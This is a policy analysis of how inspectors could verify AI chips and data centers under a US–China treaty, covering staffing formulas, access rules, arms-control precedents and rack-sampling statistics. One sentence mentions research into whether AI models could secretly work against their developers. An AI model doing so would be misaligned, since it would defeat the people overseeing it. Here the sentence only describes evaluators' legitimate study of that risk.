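### Keeping the register current

The power capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, that capacity grows by almost a quarter between the 90-day updates in the MIRI draft.

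The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the treaty's technical body must approve each transfer. This would help inspectors follow chips between sites, but approving every shipment would take an enormous amount of work at current sales volumes. A transparency agreement would need only the notice, not the approval. Companies could file one notice for each shipment, with the chips' serial numbers attached.

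New sites should go on the register before their chips arrive. Data centers open in stages over months or years, and free satellite images can show land clearing and new buildings long before the work is finished. An early entry gives inspectors time to plan a visit and gives the other side a date to check. Some of these entries will be wrong because companies change their plans. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. The register should list planned capacity separately from installed chips so that a construction delay doesn't look like missing hardware.

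## Recruiting and training inspectors

Inspecting 100 sites four times a year would take about 200 inspectors, if each visit occupied six people for ten days. Governments could probably assemble the first teams within a few months by borrowing engineers, former inspectors and linguists, because counting hardware doesn't require AI researchers. The researchers needed to check what the chips are doing would probably be harder to recruit, because AI companies pay them far more than any inspectorate does.

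### A team of six

The table shows one way to fill a team. Everyone on it would also help with the counting.

| Member | Main job on a visit | Where to borrow one |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Applies the treaty's procedures and settles disputes with the host | Former nuclear, chemical or missile inspectors |
| Data center engineer | Compares the power and cooling with the declared number of chips | Data center operators and engineering firms |
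| Chip and server specialist | Identifies chip models and reads serial numbers in sample servers | Server makers and national laboratories |
| Network engineer | Traces the links that determine which chips form one cluster | Cloud companies and national laboratories |
| Security specialist | Checks seals and cameras and protects the team's notes | Existing inspectorates and national laboratories |
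| Interpreter | Translates conversations, labels and technical records | Armed forces and foreign ministries |

National laboratories are an especially good source of inspectors. The people who maintain their supercomputers work with thousands of similar chips, and many already have security clearances. Industry staff know the newest equipment better, but a company would object to admitting an inspector who might soon work for a competitor. The armed forces supplied nearly all the American missile inspectors in 1988, but few officers have worked in an AI data center, so they would mainly provide language skills and treaty experience.

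Inspectors could do some useful checks with ordinary professional skills and no knowledge of how to train a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates two sources of evidence as usable now: cloud companies' billing records, which cover chip types, hours of use and network layout, and rough measurements of a building's power use. An accountant could compare the billing records with the declaration, and an electrical engineer could check the power figures.

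An inspectorate is more likely to need AI researchers if the agreement limits training. An operator could disguise a forbidden training run as permitted work, and an inspector who had never trained a large model would probably miss the signs. Instead of joining every visit, a small group of researchers at headquarters could review the records that several teams collected, provided the access rules let those records leave the site.

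Recruits from different backgrounds would need a common course. It could perhaps be shorter than the 20 weeks that the first chemical weapons inspectors needed, since most recruits would already know the equipment and would mainly have to learn the treaty's procedures. They could practice at government supercomputers before any company had agreed to admit them.

### How many inspectors

The number of field inspectors depends on the total working days the visits require and the days each inspector can spend in the field:

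**inspectors = sites × visits a year × team size × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector a year**

Inspecting 100 sites four times a year, with teams of six spending ten days on each visit (including travel), would take 24,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector spent 120 days a year in the field, that would require 200 inspectors. All five inputs are illustrative, although 120 days matches the yearly limit that the OPCW's health and safety staff recommended.

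The next table varies the length and frequency of visits and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

| Days per visit | 1 visit a year | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 inspectors | 100 inspectors | 300 inspectors |
| 10 | 50 inspectors | 200 inspectors | 600 inspectors |
| 20 | 100 inspectors | 400 inspectors | 1,200 inspectors |

A ten-day visit by six people takes 60 inspector-days, nearly three times the average of 21 for the OPCW's first inspections of Schedule 1 and 2 sites. At 21 inspector-days a visit, the same 400 visits would need only 70 inspectors. Planning for 60 inspector-days a visit is probably safer, because nobody has tried to count the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster under treaty rules.

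Staff numbers also determine how long the first round of inspections takes. Fifty inspectors could visit each of the 100 sites once in a year, while 200 could do it in three months. A government could work its inspectors harder for one round, as the United States did in 1988, but it could not sustain that pace.

The declaration threshold affects staffing more than any other factor. If lowering it brought in 1,000 sites, the formula would give 2,000 inspectors, close to the IAEA's entire staff in 1990. The actual need would be somewhat smaller because small clusters take less time to count, but the number of inspectors required is still a good reason to leave these clusters out of routine inspections at first.

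Permanent monitoring would also take many inspectors. Keeping two on duty around the clock at each of ten sites, in three daily shifts, would take about 183 people if each worked 120 days a year. Inspectors who lived nearby could work more days. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how the United States kept thirty inspectors living beside the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, where they checked every truck that left.

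These totals exclude managers, analysts, trainers and dropouts. Of the first 148 trainee chemical inspectors, 135 finished the course. At the same rate, an inspectorate would need about 220 trainees to end up with 200 inspectors.

### Whose inspectors they would be

States can inspect each other, create a new international inspectorate or give the job to an existing one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared these choices using an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties, which nearly always relied on the parties' own inspectors.

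These percentages show what negotiators chose, not how quickly it worked. The individual cases say more about speed:

| Who employs the inspectors | A past case | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each government | The United States set up its missile inspection agency about five months before the first inspections | Governments could transfer their own staff without agreeing on a joint budget |
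| A new international body | The OPCW needed more than four years from its first preparations, including a long wait for ratifications | Members would have to agree on a head, a budget and hiring rules first |
| An existing international body | IAEA inspectors reached Iraq six weeks after the Security Council's order | Procedures and offices exist, but few of the staff are likely to know AI hardware |

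Mutual inspection becomes harder to manage as more countries join. Two countries have to arrange two sets of inspections, one in each direction, but ten countries would have to arrange ninety. An international inspectorate needs only one relationship with each member, and governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated. For these reasons, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend creating a new organization for a multilateral AI treaty and advise against using the IAEA.

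The United States and China could begin with their own inspectors and hand inspections over to an international body if other countries joined. Each would need inspectors only for the other's sites, at two per site. If 60 of the 100 sites were American and 40 Chinese, China would need 120 inspectors and the United States 80. These totals exclude the escorts each country would also need for visiting teams.

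An international inspectorate might eventually need fewer people per site. In the Uppsala data, institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as national inspectors. If remote monitoring allowed one visit a year instead of four, the inspectorate in the example would need 50 inspectors instead of 200, plus some analysts to review the recordings.

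### Pay, tenure and outdated skills

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. They cite no source for these figures, but if they are right, even the lowest-paid of these engineers would earn almost four times as much as the highest-paid inspectors.

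The pay gap matters less if inspectors mostly count hardware, because AI companies do not usually offer data center technicians and network engineers millions of dollars. Governments could also borrow specialists from national laboratories for a year or two at their existing salaries.

Governments could afford higher pay. Paying all 200 inspectors $500,000 instead of $130,000 would add $74 million a year, about 2.5% of the cost of the chips in one 100,000-chip cluster. The pay scale is probably the harder problem, since an international organization would struggle to explain why some inspectors earned several times as much as its director. National agencies would have similar trouble with civil service rules, but they could hire a few specialists as contractors.

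Tenure limits can drive out experienced staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the OPCW's seven-year limit already causes a brain drain. If an AI inspectorate of 200 copied the limit and inspectors left at an even rate, it would have to train at least 28 replacements a year. But a new AI inspectorate could recruit team leaders from the inspectors leaving the OPCW.

A limit on tenure brings in people with recent technical experience, which matters because AI hardware changes quickly. Several new generations of chips could appear during a seven-year term. An inspectorate could set a longer limit for team leaders, whose knowledge of procedure stays useful, and send its hardware specialists back to a laboratory or company every few years. Regular short courses on new equipment would also help, ideally before the equipment appeared at a declared site.

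### Spies and conflicts of interest

Host governments will suspect that some inspectors are spies, and they may be right. The first American missile inspectors included former military attachés, whose ordinary work includes gathering information about the country where they are posted. Letting hosts reject individual inspectors, as earlier inspection rules did, would help. But if an AI inspectorate needed 200 inspectors and its list were capped at 200 names, as under the INF Treaty, it would have no spares to replace those rejected. Each government should submit more names than it needs, and submit them early, since background checks could delay the first visits.

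AI companies have raised a similar worry about independent evaluators, outside experts who test AI models for dangerous behavior. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. One proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

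That restriction would be awkward for a treaty inspectorate, which has to visit every company's sites. It could divide its staff by company, but then it could no longer send spare teams wherever they were needed. Inspectors who only count hardware also learn less than evaluators who study unreleased models. Barring inspectors from working for an AI company for a year or two after they leave would address much of the same worry, but it would make recruitment harder.

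Conflicts of interest can arise without any spying. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on the state's new auditing laws, has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments fund a common pool to pay evaluators.

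A treaty inspectorate would avoid the worst of this problem because governments would pay it and choose which sites to visit. Its staff could still own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one, so it would need safeguards. The first could follow California's rule for AI auditors, which bars people from auditing work they were materially responsible for at the audited company within the previous twelve months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Under a similar rule, an AI inspectorate could hire a cloud company's engineer immediately but send that person only to other companies' sites for the first year.

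### What domestic programs could supply

American companies and states are starting programs that create jobs for outside AI evaluators. These programs could supply some specialists, but most have barely begun, and they mostly examine models and safety practices rather than hardware.

The best-known program began as a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge.

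OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that test or study AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a team of six from Apollo working inside OpenAI for four months and a six-week assignment for Transluce. Apollo's six people would fill one of the roughly 33 teams in the staffing example.

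The access is also narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

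Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

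None of OpenAI's four assignments involves counting chips. Apollo, for instance, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. People with that experience would be most useful later, if a treaty limited AI training and its inspectors had to judge what a training run was for.

Starting in 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require companies to hire independent auditors every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The auditors will check whether a company complies with its own safety framework. The law probably covers only a handful of developers today, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

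The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that no national standards or certifications existed for such audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both could be right, because the firms may have capable people even though a treaty inspectorate couldn't yet use a certificate to identify them.

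California is building a system for identifying auditors, although its current laws don't require companies to hire any. The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for state-approved verification organizations and until 1 December 2027 to set up a separate auditor registry. Unregistered auditors can continue working until the end of 2028. Recruiters will be able to use the registry to see which standards and laws an auditor works with, but a registered auditor may have no hands-on experience with servers.

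In November, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended making independent audits mandatory. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. The proposals would increase demand for auditors and make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Legislators would first have to turn the proposals into law, and they don't return to Sacramento until 7 December.

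China has no close equivalent of the embedded evaluators. Its regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but current rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside an AI company, technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. China would therefore probably recruit from its regulators, state laboratories and companies. If the two governments wanted inspections to begin before 2028, the United States would also have to rely mainly on borrowed staff.

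## Agreeing what inspectors may see

Inspectors can't start work until the host has agreed which rooms they may enter and what they may take away. Rules for counting chips could probably be short, because the operator can cover most other things in the hall. Negotiators would need much longer to agree on access to computer logs or military sites, where the evidence of compliance may itself be secret.

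### Nine questions for the access rules

The quick options in this table need the least drafting and preparation. The others protect the host better but take longer to set up or give inspectors less evidence.

| Question | Quick option | Option that protects secrets better |
|---|---|---|
| Which buildings? | Every hall with AI chips at a declared site | Named rooms only, with an agreed route between them |
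| How much notice? | 24 hours | Several days, so that staff can cover equipment |
| How long? | Until the count is finished | A fixed number of days |
| Which instruments, and whose? | Inspectors bring ordinary scanners and tape measures | The host operates its own instruments, which inspectors test first |
| Photographs? | Inspectors photograph whatever they may see | The host takes them on request and keeps them under joint seal |
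| Interviews? | Inspectors question anyone on duty | Named staff answer agreed questions with an official present |
| Logs? | Inspectors read them on a screen at the site | The operator supplies totals, and inspectors check a sample |
| Who keeps the data? | Inspectors take their notes home | Records stay at the site under both sides' seals |
| What if the host refuses? | The team reports it and the governments discuss it | The host must offer other evidence by a deadline |

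A treaty can mix the two columns. Long notice does little harm when inspectors are counting chips at a large cluster, because an operator could hardly move 100,000 chips in a week without anyone noticing. But an operator can stop a forbidden training run in minutes, so inspectors looking for one would have to arrive at very short notice or have continuous records to check.

The host also has to accept the individual inspectors. The chemical treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the inspectorate 30 days from entry into force to send members its list of names, and members then have about 30 days to reply. Two governments could save those two months by exchanging names when they sign.

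The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the host country to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Until then, officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these challenge inspections a year. But the Executive Council must decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Negotiators could fix this by letting either government order its 20 inspections alone, though both would then probably want a lower limit.

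The rules need a penalty for refusing inspection that applies without further talks. In the MIRI draft, operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. A transparency agreement could have a milder rule that counts a hall closed to inspectors as holding as many chips as its power supply could run. A host with nothing to hide would then usually be better off letting inspectors in.

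### Access that reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an arms control deal has to meet two requirements. The inspecting state must have a good enough chance of catching cheating, and it must not learn so much that it gains a military advantage over the host. If every visit that meets the first requirement breaks the second, no deal is possible, even when both sides want one.

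Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Without inspections, a deal holds if:

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. It depends on the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period (λ), the gain from success compared with being caught and punished (G), and the cost of the effort (k). The left-hand side is what a cheat stands to lose. It depends on the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war (S) and the chance that the other side's intelligence agencies notice an effort that has not yet succeeded (τ). The discount factor, δ, makes future gains count for slightly less than present ones.

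If λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and δ is ignored, the deal holds only if τ is at least 22%. Inspections might raise τ to that level if satellites and spies can't. But inspectors might also discover where the host is weak, which would make an attack or an arms race more attractive to their own government.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its weapons programs. The office that had hidden those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to visit both. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance to inspections as evidence that he still had something to hide.

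A similar fear affected the INF Treaty talks. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile facility at any time, then decided it couldn't accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. Negotiators moved forward after 1986 with a narrower plan. It gave inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

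These cases show that fear of spying can block an agreement, but they don't prove that it is usually the main obstacle. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have so much influence only because access is risky.

A neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by telling each side only whether the other had complied, but a host might not trust one, given Iraq's experience with inspections. The MIRI draft instead requires its technical body to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing unfiltered.

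### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It asked for seven visits a year, and Moscow offered two or three.

The gap had once been much wider. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted some inspections again in a December 1962 letter, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963, the United States had lowered its demand to seven.

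They never came closer to agreeing on inspections. On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow none, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The negotiators didn't argue and said their governments would accept a narrower ban without inspections. Ten days later, the two sides agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site visits, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

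Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both figures, three inspections and seven, were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not technical findings. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* supports this, since it records disagreement within the Kennedy administration about how many inspections were necessary. The two governments also still disagreed about inspection procedures, so compromising on five inspections might not have saved the wider ban.

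Negotiators of an AI treaty could get stuck in the same way over visits per year or racks per visit. They could also resolve this the same way, by leaving out whatever needs the most intrusive checks. That can produce a treaty in days, but agreement on the omitted part may take a long time. Governments didn't complete a treaty banning underground nuclear tests until 1996.

### Why AI could make the problem worse

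*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect arms control. Daley draws on its comparison of missiles in fixed silos with biotechnology. The missiles are easy to recognize and separate from civilian life, whereas the same biotechnology tank can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI clusters fall in between, because they are large industrial sites that are fairly easy to see, but a single cluster may serve businesses, researchers, spies and soldiers.

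Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network layouts and records of how heavily the chips are used. They could also learn from these how quickly the host country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading company organizes its work. Even a series of bare totals might reveal how often a company runs experiments. The host would also have to consider what better AI systems could infer from the same data years later.

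These fears could reinforce themselves. A host worried about spying provides less data, which leaves the other side less sure of compliance. Opponents at home use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the host more worried about spying. Daley thinks AI speeds up this cycle because better analysis helps both inspectors and spies.

He proposes a design rule called filterability, under which the information the treaty requires should be separable from everything else at the site, and the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work for AI clusters against a determined government.

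Daley's cycle is plausible, but no one has observed it in AI talks. It applies most strongly to records of chip use. A single count of chips reveals much less, and a rival could already estimate much of the result from sales figures and satellite images. Settling the counting rules separately would weaken the cycle.

### A managed visit to a data center

Managed access, which the chemical treaty applies to factories, could work in a data center roughly as follows. Before the inspectors enter, the operator gives them a floor plan showing which rooms contain AI chips. Staff log off, wipe whiteboards, and cover network equipment, customer labels and anything else irrelevant to counting the chips. The inspectors leave their phones, watches and laptops at the gate.

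Inspectors first walk through every hall and count the covered racks, because opening a sample of declared racks can show that chips are missing but would never reveal an undeclared row. They then draw random numbers to choose which racks to open. They wait until they are inside to do this so that the operator can't prepare only those racks.

Inspectors can catch a large discrepancy by opening a small sample of racks. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 32 chips to a rack has 3,125 racks. If 5% of the racks held fewer chips than declared, opening 60 of them would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% did, inspectors would have to open about 300 for the same chance. At 15 minutes per rack, three pairs of inspectors could finish 60 racks in 5 hours and 300 in 25 hours.

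The operator's technician opens each rack and reads the serial numbers with the operator's scanner while an inspector watches. No foreign device touches the machines, so the inspectors cannot plant spying software. But the host could rig the scanner. To guard against this, the host could supply two identical scanners and let the inspectors choose one to use and take the other apart. The inspectors can also read some of the labels by eye.

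If the numbers don't match, the technician photographs the rack. Both sides seal the photographs in a box at the site, and the next team opens it in the host's presence. Digital logs could stay at the site too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes cryptographic commitments, which identify a file without revealing its contents. Inspectors could write down a short code calculated from each log and take it home. If the operator later changed the log, the code would no longer match.

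At the exit, the host reads the inspectors' notes, and both sides sign a form listing the racks checked, the chips found and any unresolved problems. As in the MIRI draft, no storage device leaves the building.

Inspectors would still remember what they saw, and Harack points out that people notice things unrelated to their task, whereas both sides can examine a computer program to see exactly what it records. An experienced engineer might learn something useful from the thickness of the cables or the layout of the cooling pipes, so the operator would have to decide in advance which of these details are worth hiding.

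### Military and intelligence clusters

Covers are less useful at an intelligence agency's cluster, because its size and location may themselves be secret. The MIRI draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated monitoring there. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might see this as unfair.

Governments could also leave military sites out of the inspections altogether. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal between the United States and Iran did this. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that such an agreement can still be worth having, since Iran might have rejected one that exposed its bases to American targeting.

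An exemption for AI would need a limit, such as 5% of a country's declared capacity, to stop governments from moving large numbers of chips into it. For new military halls, inspectors could count the chips before classified work begins and then watch the gate for later deliveries. They would know roughly how much computing power the hall contained, but not what the military did with it.

### Companies and their customers

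Inspectors don't need customer data to count chips. If they read the logs, they may see who rented which chips, when, and for how long. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving auditors anonymous usage reports instead. This would protect most small customers, but inspectors could probably guess who had rented 50,000 chips for three months.

The MIRI draft goes further for monitored training runs and lets officials examine the training data under supervision, with a record of each access. Scher and colleagues intend the supervision to protect material such as health records, banking data and trade secrets. A cloud company might still struggle to persuade a foreign bank that Chinese or American inspectors could safely look at the bank's files.

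Property rights matter even for a simple count. Under the American law that implemented the chemical treaty, officials need a warrant if an owner refuses entry. A new law for AI could reduce disputes by making inspections a condition of a license to run a large cluster. Scher and colleagues note that the United States already keeps two federal inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that meat producers can't slaughter animals unless inspectors are present. But these inspectors are American officials, and companies would object more to foreign ones.

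Australia's chemical weapons law could be a useful model because it covers warrants, managed access and facility agreements in a single statute (Federal Register of Legislation, 2014). It also allows warrants to be obtained by telephone, and that speed could determine whether inspectors arrive on time when there is only 24 hours' notice.

### Third countries and Taiwan

The United States and China can't authorize inspections in Malaysia or any other country that hosts their companies' chips. Daley considers these host countries' cooperation essential to a working regime. One way to get it would be to sell advanced chips only to countries that admit inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly proposes making chip imports conditional on approved regulation. Each host would still need its own agreement, so a first round of inspections could cover American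 and Chinese territory and list foreign sites as unchecked.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would object to its signing a treaty as a state. To get around this, Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement similar to the one for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT but has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

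This arrangement depends on an international inspectorate. If the United States and China only inspected each other, neither could easily check Taiwan's chip factories on behalf of both, and Taiwan would be very unlikely to admit Chinese officials. The two governments could begin counting chips in their own data centers before settling who would inspect the factories, but they would later need Taiwan's cooperation to compare those counts with factory records.

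### Whether secrecy is a real barrier

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes whole-lab inspection, which would give American and Chinese inspectors broad access to AI companies. Some skeptics think states will refuse close monitoring until technology can protect their secrets from a rival government. The article rejects this, arguing that company secrets already leak as employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. Governments can also bribe insiders or break into networks. On this view, inspectors would give a rival little it couldn't already steal.

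Some evidence supports the claim about weak security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, dated September 2024, stated that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. That meant none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a major government. Companies may have improved their security since.

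But a thief gets only some of the secrets and can't be sure they are current. Inspectors with broad access would get more of them and get them more easily, and the leading country would lose more. The AI Frontiers article also deals with companies, whose secrets may be easy to steal, and says little about military clusters.

Harack writes that states and companies limit what they reveal because they compete, but that existing technology can already help. Some recent AI chips support confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. He thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a serious attack by the United States or China. A system trustworthy enough for state secrets would need a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking.

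The disagreement matters less for a first round of inspections, because a rival couldn't learn how to train a better model from a list of serial numbers. Secrecy is a much more serious obstacle to reading logs or checking training runs, and AI Frontiers probably underestimates it there.

Politics could also change how much risk a government accepts. In a recent book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on intensive inspections. Negotiators would be better able to use such an opportunity if they already had a tested set of rules.

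### Trial visits and a model agreement

Daley wants joint technical tests to begin before governments commit to fixed treaty positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear testing, developing and trying out methods that later became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Its work took two decades, which is far too slow for AI. Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could start as separate national exercises or unofficial projects.

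*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists trial inspections of data centers as the last of five steps toward an international agency. The inspections could come much earlier. After practicing inspections at home, one government could invite the other to watch a visit to a commercial site whose owner had volunteered.

A trial should measure how often an honest operator fails the check. It should also test for leaks, for example by giving the inspectors' notes to separate analysts and asking what they can work out about the site. If the analysts can name the main customers or guess the training schedule, the rules need tightening. Negotiators would do better to argue over these results than over a number like three or seven, though they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

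Negotiators could turn the results into a model facility agreement, with standard rules and blanks for the floor plan, the protected areas and the approved instruments. Large operators often reuse the same building design, so one completed agreement might cover many sites with small changes. Two governments dealing with fairly similar buildings should be able to agree faster than the chemical treaty's preparatory body, which worked for four years without settling its model agreements for industry.

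Until a site had its own agreement, the treaty could apply the quick options in the table, which would give hosts wanting more protection a reason to complete one.

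## What inspectors could confirm with equipment that exists today

Inspectors with floor plans, scanners, power meters and cameras could confirm that a declared data center exists, estimate its computing capacity, and determine whether its chips are switched off and whether any have been removed. They couldn't yet prove what the chips are computing when they're on. Researchers published promising methods for proving this in 2026, but tested them only in simulations or on at most eight chips, while a frontier cluster has 100,000 or more.

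### A baseline inspection, step by step

The closest thing to a manual for such a visit is *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which describes how the US Commerce Department or approved auditors could check that AI chips sold abroad are still where the buyer promised to keep them. Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be working within about a year. They rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective, but too labor-intensive to use everywhere.

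Before the visit, the operator sends the inspectors a list of chips with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide them. When the inspectors arrive, they check that the staff who meet them are the ones listed.

In a 2026 criminal case, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The men allegedly staged non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

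Inspectors start by walking around and through the building with the floor plan and a laser measure. The measurements of the rooms and corridors should add up to the building's outside dimensions, and inspectors need an explanation for a gap of several meters. They also mark every door wide enough for a server, because cameras will have to cover them later.

Next, the inspectors count all the racks, including covered, empty and broken ones, and compare the total with the map. They should also open a few of the racks the operator declared as storage or networking equipment, to check for AI chips.

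The team then checks serial numbers in randomly chosen racks. Because labels are easy to fake, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering and check that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and send it a challenge. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key, and only the chip with the right key can answer correctly. This takes longer than reading a label, so inspectors might use it on only a few chips from each rack. They would also have to trust the manufacturer's list of keys, which could be awkward for Chinese inspectors checking NVIDIA chips or American inspectors checking Huawei's.

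Inspectors could check the network by following the cables between racks and counting the switch ports in use. This would show which racks can work together as one cluster and whether a fast link runs to an undeclared hall. But staff can reconnect a cable in minutes, so the result holds only while the cabling is sealed or on camera.

The inspectors also read the site's power meters, ideally while the operator briefly runs everything at full load. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 85 megawatts. If the meter showed 130 megawatts, the team should look for undeclared chips, although older chips or inefficient cooling could also explain the difference. If it showed 50, some of the declared chips might be missing or broken.

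Before leaving, the team puts seals on doors and cabinets and installs cameras at the exits. A broken seal shows the next team that someone has opened a door or cabinet. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera within view of another, so that tampering with one would appear on the other's recording. Each camera should also carry a digital certificate that proves which device the footage came from.

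Fake video is a growing problem because AI can now replace a live feed with a synthetic one. Inspectors watching remotely could test a feed by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code. Laser scanners around the equipment would give inspectors a second record that a cheat would also have to forge. The IAEA's tamper-resistant cameras are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model that seems suitable, but could not confirm that it stamps its footage with the time and place.

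### How many racks to open

Opening about 60 racks to catch a 5% shortfall, or 300 to catch a 1% one, follows from a simple formula. If a share f of the racks is false, each rack the team opens has a chance of 1 − f of being genuine. The chance that all n racks it opens are genuine is (1 − f)^n, so:

**chance of finding at least one false rack = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

The table applies this to a cluster of 100,000 chips in 3,125 racks.

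| Share of racks that are false | False racks | Chips in those racks | Racks to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 156 | About 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 31 | About 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3 | About 100 | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of racks the team should open is three divided by the false share it wants to catch. The formula assumes the cluster is much larger than the sample, so it overstates the number needed when the team opens most of the racks. For the last row, about 1,970 racks would be enough, but that is still far too many for a short visit.

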